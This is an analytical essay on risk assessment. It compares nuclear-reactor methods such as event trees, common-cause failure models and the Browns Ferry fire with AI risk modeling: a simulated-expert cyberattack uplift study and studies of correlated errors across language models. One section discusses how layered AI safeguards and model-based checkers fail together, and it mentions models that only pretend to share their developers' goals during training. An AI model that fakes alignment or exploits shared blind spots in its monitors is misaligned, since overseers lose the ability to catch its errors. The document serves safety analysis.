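With the 2025 systems, the estimated risk was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It was much higher still with the hypothetical system. The 2025 systems raised the estimated risk most for phishing by amateurs. The simulated experts attributed this increase to AI's ability to write personalized emails and gather information about targets. This is plausible, but neither benchmark measures those abilities, so the estimate depends mostly on the simulated experts' judgment.

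The size of the uplift depended heavily on who estimated it. For ransomware against small companies, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts'. The human experts also disagreed with one another much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew with the difficulty of the benchmark task. Their combined distribution was so skewed that its mean was above the 75th percentile. A lognormal distribution is that skewed only if its error factor is above about 9, compared with the 5 that the Reactor Safety Study claimed.

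The parameter that contributed most to the increases varied by scenario, though it was never the number of attempts per attacker. The simulated experts thought that a lack of infrastructure and the fear of attracting the police would limit that number. Within an attack, AI tended to help most with getting into a network, running malicious code and doing the final damage. Murray and colleagues found no consistent tendency for AI to help weak attackers more than strong ones.

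In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimated risk fell when attackers used the 2025 systems. The simulated experts argued that unreliable AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues identified a second cause, which has nothing to do with attackers. For quantities such as damage, the mean depends on the lowest value *a*, the most likely value *m* and the highest value *b*:

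mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

Suppose the baseline damage is most likely $1 million but could be anything from $0.5 million to $10 million. The mean is $2.4 million. A simulated expert then raises the most likely value to $1.2 million but gives a range of only $0.9 million to $1.5 million. This halves the mean to $1.2 million, even though the expert thinks AI makes the attack more damaging. The simulated experts often narrowed the ranges in this way.

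Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. They consider the results more useful for comparisons, such as judging which defenses to strengthen first. The NRC took a similar position on the Reactor Safety Study in 1979. But narrowing the ranges lowered some parameters and not others, so it could have distorted the comparisons too.

### Orders of magnitude instead of precise probabilities

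*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework, called PRA for AI, that gives up precision to cover more kinds of harm. Assessors start with the AI system and search for hazards, whereas SaferAI's analysts start with a known type of attack.

An assessor works through four lists: what the system can do, what specialist knowledge it has, what tools and access it has, and which parts of society it could harm. For each item, the assessor imagines the highest level plausible for that system, holds everything else fixed, and asks what new harms would be possible. For example, a system with access to email accounts might be able to run a fraud if it got better at planning. The assessor looks for harms from failure, such as a wrong diagnosis, and harms from success, such as competent help for a criminal. In deeper assessments, the assessor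 also considers items in pairs, since knowledge of hacking, for example, is more dangerous in a system with access to a power company's network.

The assessor then traces each path forward from the system to the harm, as in an event tree, and back from the harm to its causes, as in a fault tree. Each scenario gets one of nine likelihood bands, from below one in a trillion to above one in ten, and one of six severity bands, from marginal harm to global catastrophe. A table converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9.

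To choose a likelihood band, the assessor can break the scenario into steps. Wisakanto and colleagues give a simplified formula:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose there is a 50% chance that a system has a dangerous capability, a 1% chance that someone misuses the capability if the system has it, and a 2% chance that the misuse causes harm. The probability of the scenario is 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000.

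Broad bands prevent false precision, but multiplying them compounds the uncertainty. If the assessor knows each of the three probabilities only to within a tenfold range, their product could lie anywhere in a thousandfold range.

The framework also combines scenarios differently from a reactor analysis, which adds up their probabilities. Its summary shows the highest risk level among the scenarios, so that several low estimates can't dilute a high one. But if ten independent scenarios each have a probability of one in 10,000, the chance that at least one happens is about one in 1,000, and the summary would show the same level as for a single scenario. A reader would have to check the accompanying count of scenarios to notice the difference.

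### From a test result to the risk of an epidemic

Other researchers have started from a hypothetical test result and estimated how much it would change the risk of a particular disaster. Luca Righetti did this for deliberate epidemics in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), and John Halstead and Righetti did it for self-spreading malware in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2025). Murray and colleagues illustrate this reasoning by asking how much more likely an epidemic started by a lone terrorist would become if AI raised by 10 percentage points the share of science undergraduates who could make a pathogen as complex as influenza.

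The effect of a 10-point rise depends on the baseline. If 2% of the students could already do it, six times as many would now be capable. If 50% could, the number would grow by only a fifth. The risk would rise in the same proportion only if the newly capable people were as likely as the others to attempt an attack and no more likely to be stopped by other obstacles. A trial with students can measure ability but not intentions, so the analyst needs separate estimates of how many people would try and what else might stop them.

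The historical record is of limited help. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper bound on the risk, as reactor-years without a meltdown did for reactors. But thirty years without an event would rule out, with 95% confidence, only frequencies above about one event every ten years.

### The 2026 workshop

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modeling and policy. Its authors include developers of SaferAI's method, of PRA for AI and of a competing proposal, so it isn't an outside review, but it openly discusses the weaknesses of all such models.

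It mainly compares SaferAI's method with a Bayesian network that Jackson and several coauthors proposed earlier in 2026 for setting risk thresholds. A Bayesian network is a diagram with arrows from each variable to the ones it influences. Each variable has a table of probabilities for every combination of its influences. For example, the chance that an attack succeeds might depend on the attacker's skill and on how quickly the target repairs known flaws. SaferAI also uses these networks, but mainly to combine the steps of one type of attack. The Jackson proposal leaves out the details of individual attacks and represents the conditions, including defenses, that determine whether the threat as a whole has crossed a limit.

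A Bayesian network makes it easier to include the balance between attackers and defenders, but its probability tables grow quickly. A yes-or-no variable needs eight probabilities if it has three yes-or-no influences and 1,024 if it has ten, and there is little data for any of them. A standard Bayesian network also can't contain loops, so it can't directly represent attackers and defenders repeatedly adapting to each other.

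Many participants expected the field to need several models because different decisions require different kinds of estimates. A regulator enforcing a threshold needs a cautious upper estimate, while a company choosing between two defenses needs only a rough comparison. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with different assumptions can be useful together if they rank the defenses in the same order, even when their damage estimates differ. That agreement would be less reassuring if the models relied on the same experts or benchmarks.

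### Comparison with reactor analysis

Jackson and colleagues list three sources of data that AI risk models can use in place of equipment failure records: experiments (including benchmarks), records of past incidents, and expert judgment.

A generator's test record gives a direct estimate of its failure rate. Benchmark scores are the AI evidence most like that record, but an expert has to judge what they imply about risk. If an AI system solves 55% of a set of hacking puzzles, nobody can calculate from this how many more companies criminals will attack.

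Incident records count real attacks, which makes them closer to equipment records in one respect, but they seldom show what AI contributed. As more attackers adopt AI, it will also become harder to find attacks made without AI to use as a baseline. Trials that compare people with and without AI avoid both problems, but researchers can't realistically run one in which a state's best hackers attack real espionage targets.

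Wisakanto and colleagues point out that modern AI systems, unlike most hardware, don't break down easily into parts whose failure rates an analyst could combine. SaferAI avoids this problem by dividing the attack into steps instead of dividing the AI system into parts. This approach suits cyberattacks, which have a standard catalog of steps. According to Jackson and colleagues, no equivalent catalog exists for loss of control, manipulation, or chemical and biological weapons.

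Unlike a reactor's components, human attackers may look for the weakest point in a system and try another route when the first is blocked. A defense that halves the success rate of one method may therefore reduce the total damage by much less than half. Defenders respond too, but the cyber study didn't model new defenses, on the grounds that attackers would probably adopt AI faster. It also assumed that attackers could get around any safeguards built into the AI systems. Both choices raise the estimates, while the neglect of extreme losses lowers them. The Reactor Safety Study also had known errors in both directions.

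Finally, AI systems change much faster than reactors. In May 2024 one of the leading models, GPT-4o, solved 12.5% of the tasks in Cybench, and by October 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55%. A developer can also alter an existing system by retraining it or connecting it to new tools. SaferAI designed its curves so that when a new system comes out, an analyst can look up its benchmark score instead of questioning the experts again. But once a system solves every task in the benchmark, any more capable system gets the same score and therefore the same estimated risk.

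## Common-cause failure in reactors

Multiplying small probabilities quickly produces very small ones. Lewis and colleagues gave the example of an accident that requires three separate failures, each with a probability of one in 100. If the failures are independent, the probability of the accident is one in a million. Engineers can learn a lot about such a system before it harms anyone, because in 10,000 trials each failure would happen about 100 times, while the chance of an accident would be only 1%.

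A single shared cause can make this estimate far too low. Suppose a flood disables all three safeguards in one trial out of 10,000. The accident is then about 100 times more likely than estimated. This would be hard to notice in the failure records, because each safeguard would fail about 101 times in 10,000 trials instead of 100.

A common-cause failure is the failure of several supposedly separate components through one shared cause. It differs from three other ways in which a plant can lose both of its backup generators:

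- By coincidence, one engine may crack a piston on the night that the other's starter jams. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the right answer.
- One failure may trigger the next, as when the first generator stops and the second burns out under the extra load. The analyst gives the second generator a higher failure probability for cases in which the first has already failed.
- Both generators may depend on equipment that the analyst knows they share, such as a fuel tank. The analyst adds the tank to the fault tree as one failure that stops both.

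Two machines can fail from a common cause even when the plant's drawings show no connection between them. The same technician may have misadjusted both, or both may contain the same flawed part. Analysts look for a coupling factor, meaning whatever exposes both machines to the same trouble, such as a common manufacturer, maintenance crew or room. They can add each factor they identify to the fault tree, but they need a statistical allowance for those they haven't identified.

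### The Browns Ferry fire

On March 22, 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama was using a candle to look for air leaks. According to the NRC's *The Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant Fire of 1975* (2009), the flame ignited a temporary polyurethane seal around some electrical cables. The fire spread through the cables into the Unit 1 reactor building. Thousands of cables burned for about seven and a half hours, according to the NRC's *Before the Browns Ferry Fire* (2013), and the damage disabled all of Unit 1's emergency core cooling systems and many of Unit 2's.

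The NRC's *Cable Tray Fire Causes Extensive Damage at Browns Ferry* gives the sequence of events at Unit 1, which was running at full power when the fire started.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:20 p.m. | The fire starts. |
| About 12:40 | Controls and instruments for the emergency cooling systems begin to behave strangely. |
| 12:51 | An operator shuts down the reactor. |
| 12:54 | Electrical boards that supply the cooling systems lose power. |
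| 1:00 | The main steam valves close, which cuts the reactor off from its condenser and stops the steam-driven feedwater pumps. |
| 1:20 | Operators open relief valves to lower the pressure, so that weaker pumps can supply water. |
| 6:00 | The relief valves close again. Only the pumps for the control rod drives can still supply water. |
| 9:50 | Operators regain control of the relief valves, and the weaker pumps resume. |
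| Next morning | Normal shutdown cooling begins. |

The weaker pumps were condensate booster pumps, which were not part of the emergency cooling system. While the operators were lowering the pressure, the water fell from its normal level of about 5 meters above the fuel to 1.2 meters above it.

The plant had two redundant sets of safety equipment so that one could fail without endangering the reactor. The fire affected both, which the trade journal NEI Magazine describes as unexpected and a serious failure of the plant's safety program. Control panel lights also gave false readings, so the operators lost equipment and reliable information at the same time. Lewis and colleagues reported that the plant had violated the rules for keeping cables apart, which were meant to stop a fire in one cable tray from disabling redundant systems. An analyst working from the design would therefore have overestimated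 how well the cables were separated.

People disagreed about how close the reactor came to melting. According to a 1976 article in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, which the NRC reproduced, the core had adequate water throughout, and operators could also have borrowed pumps from Unit 2, realigned valves to use other pumps, or restored another cooling system by installing a short piece of pipe stored nearby. Lewis and colleagues declined to say whether the fire was a near miss, but they called it the most serious accident yet at an American commercial reactor of this general type and credited human intervention with saving the reactor. The two accounts are compatible, because the plant had spare ways to supply water but several depended on people improvising during a fire.

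Rasmussen's team argued that common-cause failures need no separate treatment, because an analyst can allow for them in the failure probability of each component. Defenders of the study added that a shared cause can melt the core only through a sequence on one of the event trees. Lewis and colleagues accepted this logic but pointed out that the team had kept only the event trees that looked reasonably likely under ordinary analysis, and a shared cause such as a fire might start a sequence that the team had discarded.

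They thought the best protection was to deal with the initiating events, most of which engineers already knew. Their list included fires, earthquakes, explosions, massive electrical failures, human errors and tsunamis. A tsunami disabled backup power at Fukushima in 2011. The NRC addressed fire with guidelines in 1976 and binding rules in 1980. These measures could make a plant safer without anyone calculating how often several systems would fail together.

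### The control-rod calculation

Control rods stop the nuclear reaction when they enter a reactor's core. The Reactor Safety Study tried to calculate the probability that three particular neighboring rods in a boiling-water reactor would all fail to enter. The probability of one rod failing was 10⁻⁴, or one in 10,000.

The team made two simple models. In the lower one, the rods fail independently:

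10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻¹²

In the upper one, all three rods fail on 1% of the occasions when one fails:

0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶

These results differ by a factor of a million. The team took their geometric mean, which is the square root of their product:

√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

The team called this procedure the square-root bounding model. In principle, an analyst who can't tell which model is right should list every possible model, multiply each one's result by the probability that it is correct, and add up the products. The team couldn't make such a list, so it assumed that the possible results followed a lognormal distribution and that its two models' results were equally far from the median on a logarithmic scale.

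Lewis and colleagues considered both assumptions arbitrary. The lower model was absurdly optimistic, and nothing showed that the upper one was equally far from the truth in the other direction. The team also had no evidence for the lognormal distribution, although the result depended heavily on it. With a normal distribution, the middle would be the ordinary average of the two models' results, about 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 500 times the team's figure. Lewis and colleagues round this average to 10⁻⁶.

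Even if the lognormal assumption is correct, the geometric mean gives the median of the distribution, while the probability of an accident depends on the mean. If the two models' results are the 5th and 95th percentiles, the error factor is 1,000 and the mean is about 7 × 10⁻⁶. This is higher than the upper model's result and about 7,000 times the figure the team used.

A small amount of evidence was available for the shutdown system as a whole. During a test of an American-designed reactor in Germany, engineers had found the entire system inoperable. NRC staff counted this as one failure in 659 reactor-years, or 0.0015 per reactor-year. With monthly tests, such a fault would go unnoticed for about two weeks on average:

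0.0015 × 2/52 ≈ 0.00006

The system would therefore fail about six times in 100,000 demands, four to five times the Reactor Safety Study's estimate. (The 10⁻⁹ figure applies to three particular rods, so it isn't comparable.) But this rate is estimated from a single event, so the true rate could easily be nearly five times higher or 20 times lower, a range that includes the study's estimate.

Rasmussen's team had taken a square root to produce one precise-looking figure, which hid a millionfold disagreement between its models. Lewis and colleagues would have preferred bounds here to a single number. The bounds have to be narrow enough to be useful, which rules out a lower bound that assumes failures are completely independent. Lewis and colleagues suggested that analysts calculate the bounds in several ways to see how far they move.

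### The beta factor and later models

In 1975 the engineer Karl Fleming proposed a simpler method, which starts from failure records. The beta factor, β, is the fraction of a component's failures that also disable its redundant partners. If each of two units fails with probability Q, then the probability that both fail is approximately:

βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

The first term covers shared causes and the second covers coincidences. Suppose Q is 10⁻³ and β is 0.1. Shared causes then contribute 10⁻⁴ and coincidences about 8 × 10⁻⁷, so the pair fails about once in 10,000 demands. If the failures were independent, the pair would fail once in a million demands.

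| Identical units | Chance that all fail if independent | Chance that all fail with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁹ | 1.00 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 4 | 10⁻¹² | 1.00 × 10⁻⁴ |

Adding a second unit makes the system about ten times safer, but adding a third improves safety by less than 1%. Reducing β to 0.05, perhaps by having different crews maintain the two units, would improve safety far more than adding a third unit.

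Assuming independence causes a larger proportional error when components are more reliable. In the generator example, each generator fails with a probability of about 0.05, counting both bad engines and closed valves, so the probability of losing both would be 0.0025 if the failures were independent. A beta factor of 0.1 raises that to about 0.007, which nearly triples the core damage frequency. For the more reliable units in the table, the same beta factor raises the result a hundredfold.

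The beta-factor model treats every shared cause as disabling the whole group. That is reasonable for a pair but often too pessimistic for larger groups, because a bad batch of parts might affect two pumps out of three. The multiple Greek letter model adds a second parameter, γ, the fraction of shared failures that affect at least two of a unit's partners instead of only one. For a group of three, the probabilities are:

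one particular unit fails alone: (1 − β)Q

two particular units fail together, but not the third: ½β(1 − γ)Q

all three fail together: βγQ

With Q and β as before and γ at 0.5, the probability that two particular units fail together is about 7.5 × 10⁻⁵, including cases in which the third also fails. The probability that all three fail is 5 × 10⁻⁵, so adding the third unit now reduces the risk of total failure by a third. Larger groups need another parameter for each additional unit.

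Analysts can calculate the parameters of the alpha-factor model more directly from event counts. Each alpha is the fraction of failure events that involve a given number of units. Suppose records for groups of three units contain 100 events, of which 95 disabled one unit, three disabled two and two disabled all three. The alphas are then 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02. Degonish (2026), in *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates*, describes the alpha-factor model as one of the standard models in American plants. The NRC's handbook for analyzing plant events covers it along with the two older models.

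To convert alphas into probabilities, an analyst must know how the plants test their equipment. If they test all three units together, the 100 events appear as 107 failed units, of which six belong to triple failures, so the chance that a failed unit is part of a triple failure is 6/107, or 5.6%. If they test the units in turn and check the other two only when one fails, 100 tests find a failed unit and two of those reveal a triple failure, so the chance is 2%. With Q at 10⁻³, the probability of losing all three units is 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ in the first case and 2 × 10⁻⁵ in the second. Using the wrong formula therefore makes the estimate wrong by almost a factor of three.

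### Borrowing data from other plants

No single plant can measure these parameters well. If the pair of units with a beta factor of 0.1 is tested every month, the two units will fail together about once every 800 years. Across a hundred plants with such a pair, this would happen about once every eight years.

Analysts therefore pool the records. For the NRC's common-cause database, they screen reports of equipment failures, code the relevant events, and calculate alpha factors with an uncertainty distribution for each. Even the pooled records are thin. *Estimation Techniques for Common Cause Failure Events* (Kelly and Hemphill, 1988) compared five kinds of estimator, including the beta factor and the multiple Greek letter model, on simulated data that imitated sparse records from different plants. With simulated data, researchers can check estimates against the true values, which nobody knows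 for real plants.

An event at one plant may not be possible at another. Mud clogging the pumps at a river site is little evidence about the pumps at a plant with clean water. The plants may also have different numbers of the same component. Suppose a shared fault disabled two of the four pumps at one plant, and an analyst wants to apply the event to a plant with two pumps. If every pair of the four pumps was equally likely to fail, the fault would have had a one in six chance of disabling both pumps at the second plant and a two in three chance of disabling exactly one. Going from two pumps to four requires judgment, because the analyst can't tell from the record whether the fault would have spread to the additional pumps.

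Deciding which components belong in a group also takes judgment. The NRC groups components that share features such as purpose, manufacturer, maintenance and environment. Its analysts have also had to consider shared failures across separate reactors at one site. The fire at Browns Ferry, for example, damaged cooling systems at two reactors.

A beta factor estimated from pooled records may not apply to a particular plant, yet analysts often combine it with that plant's own failure rate. Suppose that a plant with the usual 10⁻³ failure rate and a beta factor of 0.1 eliminates nine-tenths of its independent failures but none of its shared ones. Each unit's failure rate falls to 1.9 × 10⁻⁴, but the chance of losing both units stays at 10⁻⁴, so the beta factor rises to more than 0.5. An analyst who still used 0.1 would calculate the chance of losing both as 1.9 × 10⁻⁵, which is too low by a factor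 of about five.

### Limits on what a designer may claim

British regulators responded to this uncertainty by limiting the reliability that a designer may claim. In its safety assessment principles, the Office for Nuclear Regulation advises that claims about common-cause failure should generally be no better than one failure in 100,000 demands. For a complex or novel system, the limit may be one in 10,000 or one in 1,000.

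A designer whose fault tree gives 10⁻⁹ for four identical trains can therefore claim no better than 10⁻⁵, and adding a fifth identical train does not lower that limit. The rule would also have prevented anyone from using 10⁻⁹ for the three control rods.

The limit is a judgment about how low a failure probability the available data and methods can support. It may be too strict for a simple, well-tested device and too lenient for a badly maintained system. But if an analyst leaves a shared cause out of the fault tree, the calculated failure probability can come out too low, while the limit stays the same. A designer who needs a lower overall failure probability has to add a second safety system that works differently from the first.

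### Do different designs fail independently?

This approach, called design diversity, aims to remove shared causes by making the redundant parts different. It is especially important for software. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* explains that hardware redundancy works well when machines fail through physical wear, because wear can disable them at different times. Faults in a program, however, are present from the start. Three copies of the same program contain the same faults, so the beta factor for these faults is 1.

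In N-version programming, separate teams write different programs to the same specification. A computer runs all of them and accepts the majority's answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) lists some early uses. The Airbus A310 controlled part of its wing flaps with two programs on different microprocessors, and disconnected the system if they disagreed. Swedish railways used two programs for signals around Gothenburg, and turned the lights red if they disagreed. Both designs had a safe state. Engineers had also proposed the technique for shutting down reactors.

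Some proponents argued that each program could be less reliable, since the vote among the programs would correct its mistakes. One suggestion was even to buy the programs by mail order from hobbyists. These arguments assumed that programs written independently would fail independently. Knight and Leveson doubted this, because people solving a hard problem often make the same mistakes without consulting one another.

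They tested it with 27 programs by students at two universities. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The problem came from an aerospace company. Other researchers had written a specification for an earlier experiment and found ambiguities in it, so Knight and Leveson rewrote it before giving it to the students. The students could not discuss the work with one another. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, since a shared set might have removed the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of an extensively tested reference program.

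Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right on more than 99% of the inputs. But as many as eight programs failed on the same input, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independent failures at the 99% confidence level.

In a later paper they compared their results with those of a NASA project in which teams from four universities wrote 20 programs. The last column below gives an estimate of how often a vote among three programs would fail if the programs failed independently, each at the average rate.

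| Experiment | Average failure rate of one program | Observed failure rate of three voting | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 0.0007 | 0.00004 | 0.0000015 |
| NASA | 0.006 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, voting reduced the failure rate by a factor of about 17, but it would have reduced it by a factor of nearly 500 if the programs had failed independently. In the NASA project, the observed rate was only about twice the rate expected if the programs had failed independently. Assuming independence was wrong in both cases, but the size of the resulting error varied too much to use either result as a general correction for other software.

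Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already worked out in 1985 why separate work doesn't guarantee separate failures. Some inputs are harder than others, and a hard input raises the failure probability of every program. If θ is the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a given input, then:

P(two programs both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Suppose that 99% of inputs are easy and never cause a failure, while on the other 1% each program fails with a probability of 0.07. The average failure rate is 0.0007, so treating the failures as independent gives a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁷ that both programs fail. The correct answer is 0.01 × 0.07², or about 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is 100 times higher even though the programmers never influence one another. The same formula applies to two pumps that are both more likely to fail in extreme heat.

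### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Avizienis blamed a "casual programming process" and classroom programmers. Other critics said that 200 tests were too few and that the students had not followed proper development standards.

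Knight and Leveson replied that the students had tested their own programs before the 200 acceptance tests, and that the programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. They also pointed to the NASA programs, whose developers used a process similar to the one Avizienis recommended. A team including one of the critics had found that those programs did not fail independently either.

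The critics also argued that identical faults had been rare in a UCLA experiment with six programs. Developers had removed 82 faults before the programs were accepted, and only one pair was identical. But voting fails when programs give wrong answers at the same time, whether or not their faults are identical. Knight and Leveson had found programs that failed together because of faults in apparently unrelated parts of the code. They found no evidence that the UCLA researchers had tested for independence.

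Knight and Leveson's reply is convincing on the narrow question. They had claimed only that independence did not hold for their particular problem, and the critics offered no data against that. The critics may still have been right that better development methods would reduce shared failures. Knight and Leveson said nobody had run the controlled experiment needed to find out.

Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot justify assuming that programs fail independently at the reliability life-critical systems require. For example, if two programs each fail once in 10,000 runs and their failures are independent, they fail together once in 100 million runs. Confirming with 95% confidence that the joint failure rate is no higher than that would take about 300 million runs without a joint failure.

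Cost had also limited the use of N-version programming, since three versions cost about three times as much as one. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people are experimenting with many versions again. The students' programs were written by 27 different people and still failed together, and versions from a single model would have less diverse origins.

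## Shared causes of failure in AI safeguards and attack models

AI risk estimates involve multiplying probabilities in two main places. A developer with several safeguards may multiply the chances that each one fails, and an analyst modeling an attack multiplies the chances that each step succeeds. Either result can be badly wrong if a shared cause affects several of the safeguards or steps.

### Layered safeguards

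No single safeguard for AI is very reliable, so developers use several at once, an approach engineers call defense in depth. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that Google DeepMind and OpenAI both appeal to this principle. For example, a developer might train a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, screen the requests with one filter and the answers with another, and monitor accounts for misuse.

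Suppose that each of these four layers misses 5% of dangerous requests. If the layers fail independently, all four miss the same request with probability 0.05⁴, or about one in 160,000. Now suppose that a fifth of each layer's misses come from a shared cause that defeats all four. About 1% of dangerous requests then get through, 1,600 times as many as if the layers failed independently. Testing each layer separately would not reveal the difference, because each would still miss 5%.

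Several shared causes are plausible. The filters may be versions of the chatbot they protect, or may have learned from the same data. If the developer checked every layer with the same tests, any weakness those tests miss can remain in every layer. A team rushing to meet a release date may cut short the work on all four layers. One attacker may also adapt to the whole system.

Dung and Mai compared seven methods for making AI systems safe against seven conditions that could defeat them, such as a sudden jump in capabilities or a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals during training. Three of the methods are cheap and fit easily into current training: learning from human ratings, learning from AI ratings, and training a strong model on a weaker model's answers. By their assessment, every condition that threatens the first of these also threatens the other two, but only one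 condition threatens both of two less established methods: having AI systems debate each other before a human judge, and altering the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty.

Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory. They based the ratings on argument and published research and did not measure failure rates. They counted a condition as a threat to a method if it gave the method a non-negligible chance of failing, so two methods with the same threats might still fail at different times.

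In at least one case, two safeguards overlapped more than expected. Researchers proposed "unlearning", which aims to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, as a complement to training the model to refuse. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, cite a later finding that the two were functionally similar.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) raises the same concern about software. If one kind of model writes a program, defends it and tests it, a flaw that this kind of model tends to miss can pass through all three stages. Using different models would help only if they make different mistakes.

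### Do different models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. In one set, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. In another set, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

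Random choice is a low standard, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. These figures also don't show how often two models are wrong on the same question, which matters more for a safeguard. A measure called error consistency addresses this:

k = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

"Observed" is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and "expected" is what that share would be if their errors were independent. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would match on 82% of questions by chance. If they actually match on 91%, k is 0.5, and both are wrong on 5.5% of questions instead of 1%.

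Goel and colleagues refined this measure to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to use the probability that each model assigns to each answer. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this trend.

In one study, nine models judged the answers of 39 others. The judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. One judge, a Qwen model, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%. A developer who uses one model to check another should therefore expect the checker to miss some of the errors it would make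 itself.

More recent work suggests that results for pairs of models can understate the problem for larger groups. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measured how often 67 frontier models were all wrong at once. On open-ended problems in mathematics, coding and science, estimates based on the correlations between pairs were too low by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3. On multiple-choice tests, the models were almost never all wrong. One set of science questions gave both results, depending on whether the models were given options. With enough models, one will probably pick the right option by luck, so multiple-choice tests may be a poor guide to joint failure in practice.

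The effect of shared errors also depends on how a developer combines the models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that a majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and that figure is more relevant to a safeguard that blocks a request when any layer objects. (Such a safeguard would also block more harmless requests.)

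All 15 models were wrong together on 1.6% of the questions. The best model was wrong on 9.5%, so the other 14 also failed on about 17% of the questions it missed. This corresponds roughly to a beta factor of 0.17. If the models had erred independently, all 15 would have failed together on only about three questions in 100,000, even if each were wrong half the time.

Deliberately choosing different models may do little to reduce shared failures. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared the 200 most diverse groups of five models with other groups of similar ability. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement, the diverse groups' agreement on wrong answers was only 0.04 lower, and the uncertainty range included no difference.

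Shared errors also affect risk models that use AI systems in place of human experts. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations of unfamiliar quantities. The models' average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 when extreme values counted for less. At 0.65, averaging 15 equally good models would reduce the typical error by about 18%, compared with 74% if their errors were independent. SaferAI's five simulated cybersecurity experts were all the same model with different instructions, so averaging their answers could not remove that model's own errors.

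### Chains of attack steps

Suppose that an attack has five steps and that attackers complete each one 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. But suppose half the attackers are skilled and complete each step 50% of the time, while the rest manage only 10%. The average for each step is still 30%, but the attack now succeeds more than six times as often:

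(0.5⁵ + 0.1⁵) / 2 = 1.6%

Nearly all the successes come from the skilled half. The same arithmetic explains why separately written programs fail together on hard inputs.

AI can link the steps in this way because its capabilities tend to improve together. In their workshop report, Jackson and colleagues give the example of a system that is good at creating malware and so is probably also good at evading detection. They found that most current risk models still assume independent parameters, which they called "rarely justified".

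The cyber study by Murray and colleagues is a partial exception. They asked experts for the chance of completing each step given success at the previous one. In the example above, the correct answers would be about 30%, 43%, 48%, 50% and 50%, because the attackers who get further are mostly skilled. Multiplying these gives the right total of 1.6%. But the expert has to remember that the attacker has completed all the earlier steps. An expert who considered only the previous step would answer 43% for every step after the first, giving a total of 1.1%.

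Murray and colleagues also linked the steps to the AI system's benchmark score. In each run of the simulation, they took every parameter from the same expert, so that one expert's high estimates stayed together. They acknowledge that a higher chance of success would probably attract more attackers, but they did not model this link.

An estimate can be too low if it ignores the link between the number of attackers and their success rate. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI proves very useful to ransomware gangs, and each gang attacks once. If AI is very useful, 90 gangs attack and 12% succeed. Otherwise, 30 gangs attack and 4% succeed. Multiplying the average number of gangs (60) by the average success rate (8%) gives 4.8 expected successes. The correct figure is 6, the average of 10.8 successes in the first case and 1.2 in the second.

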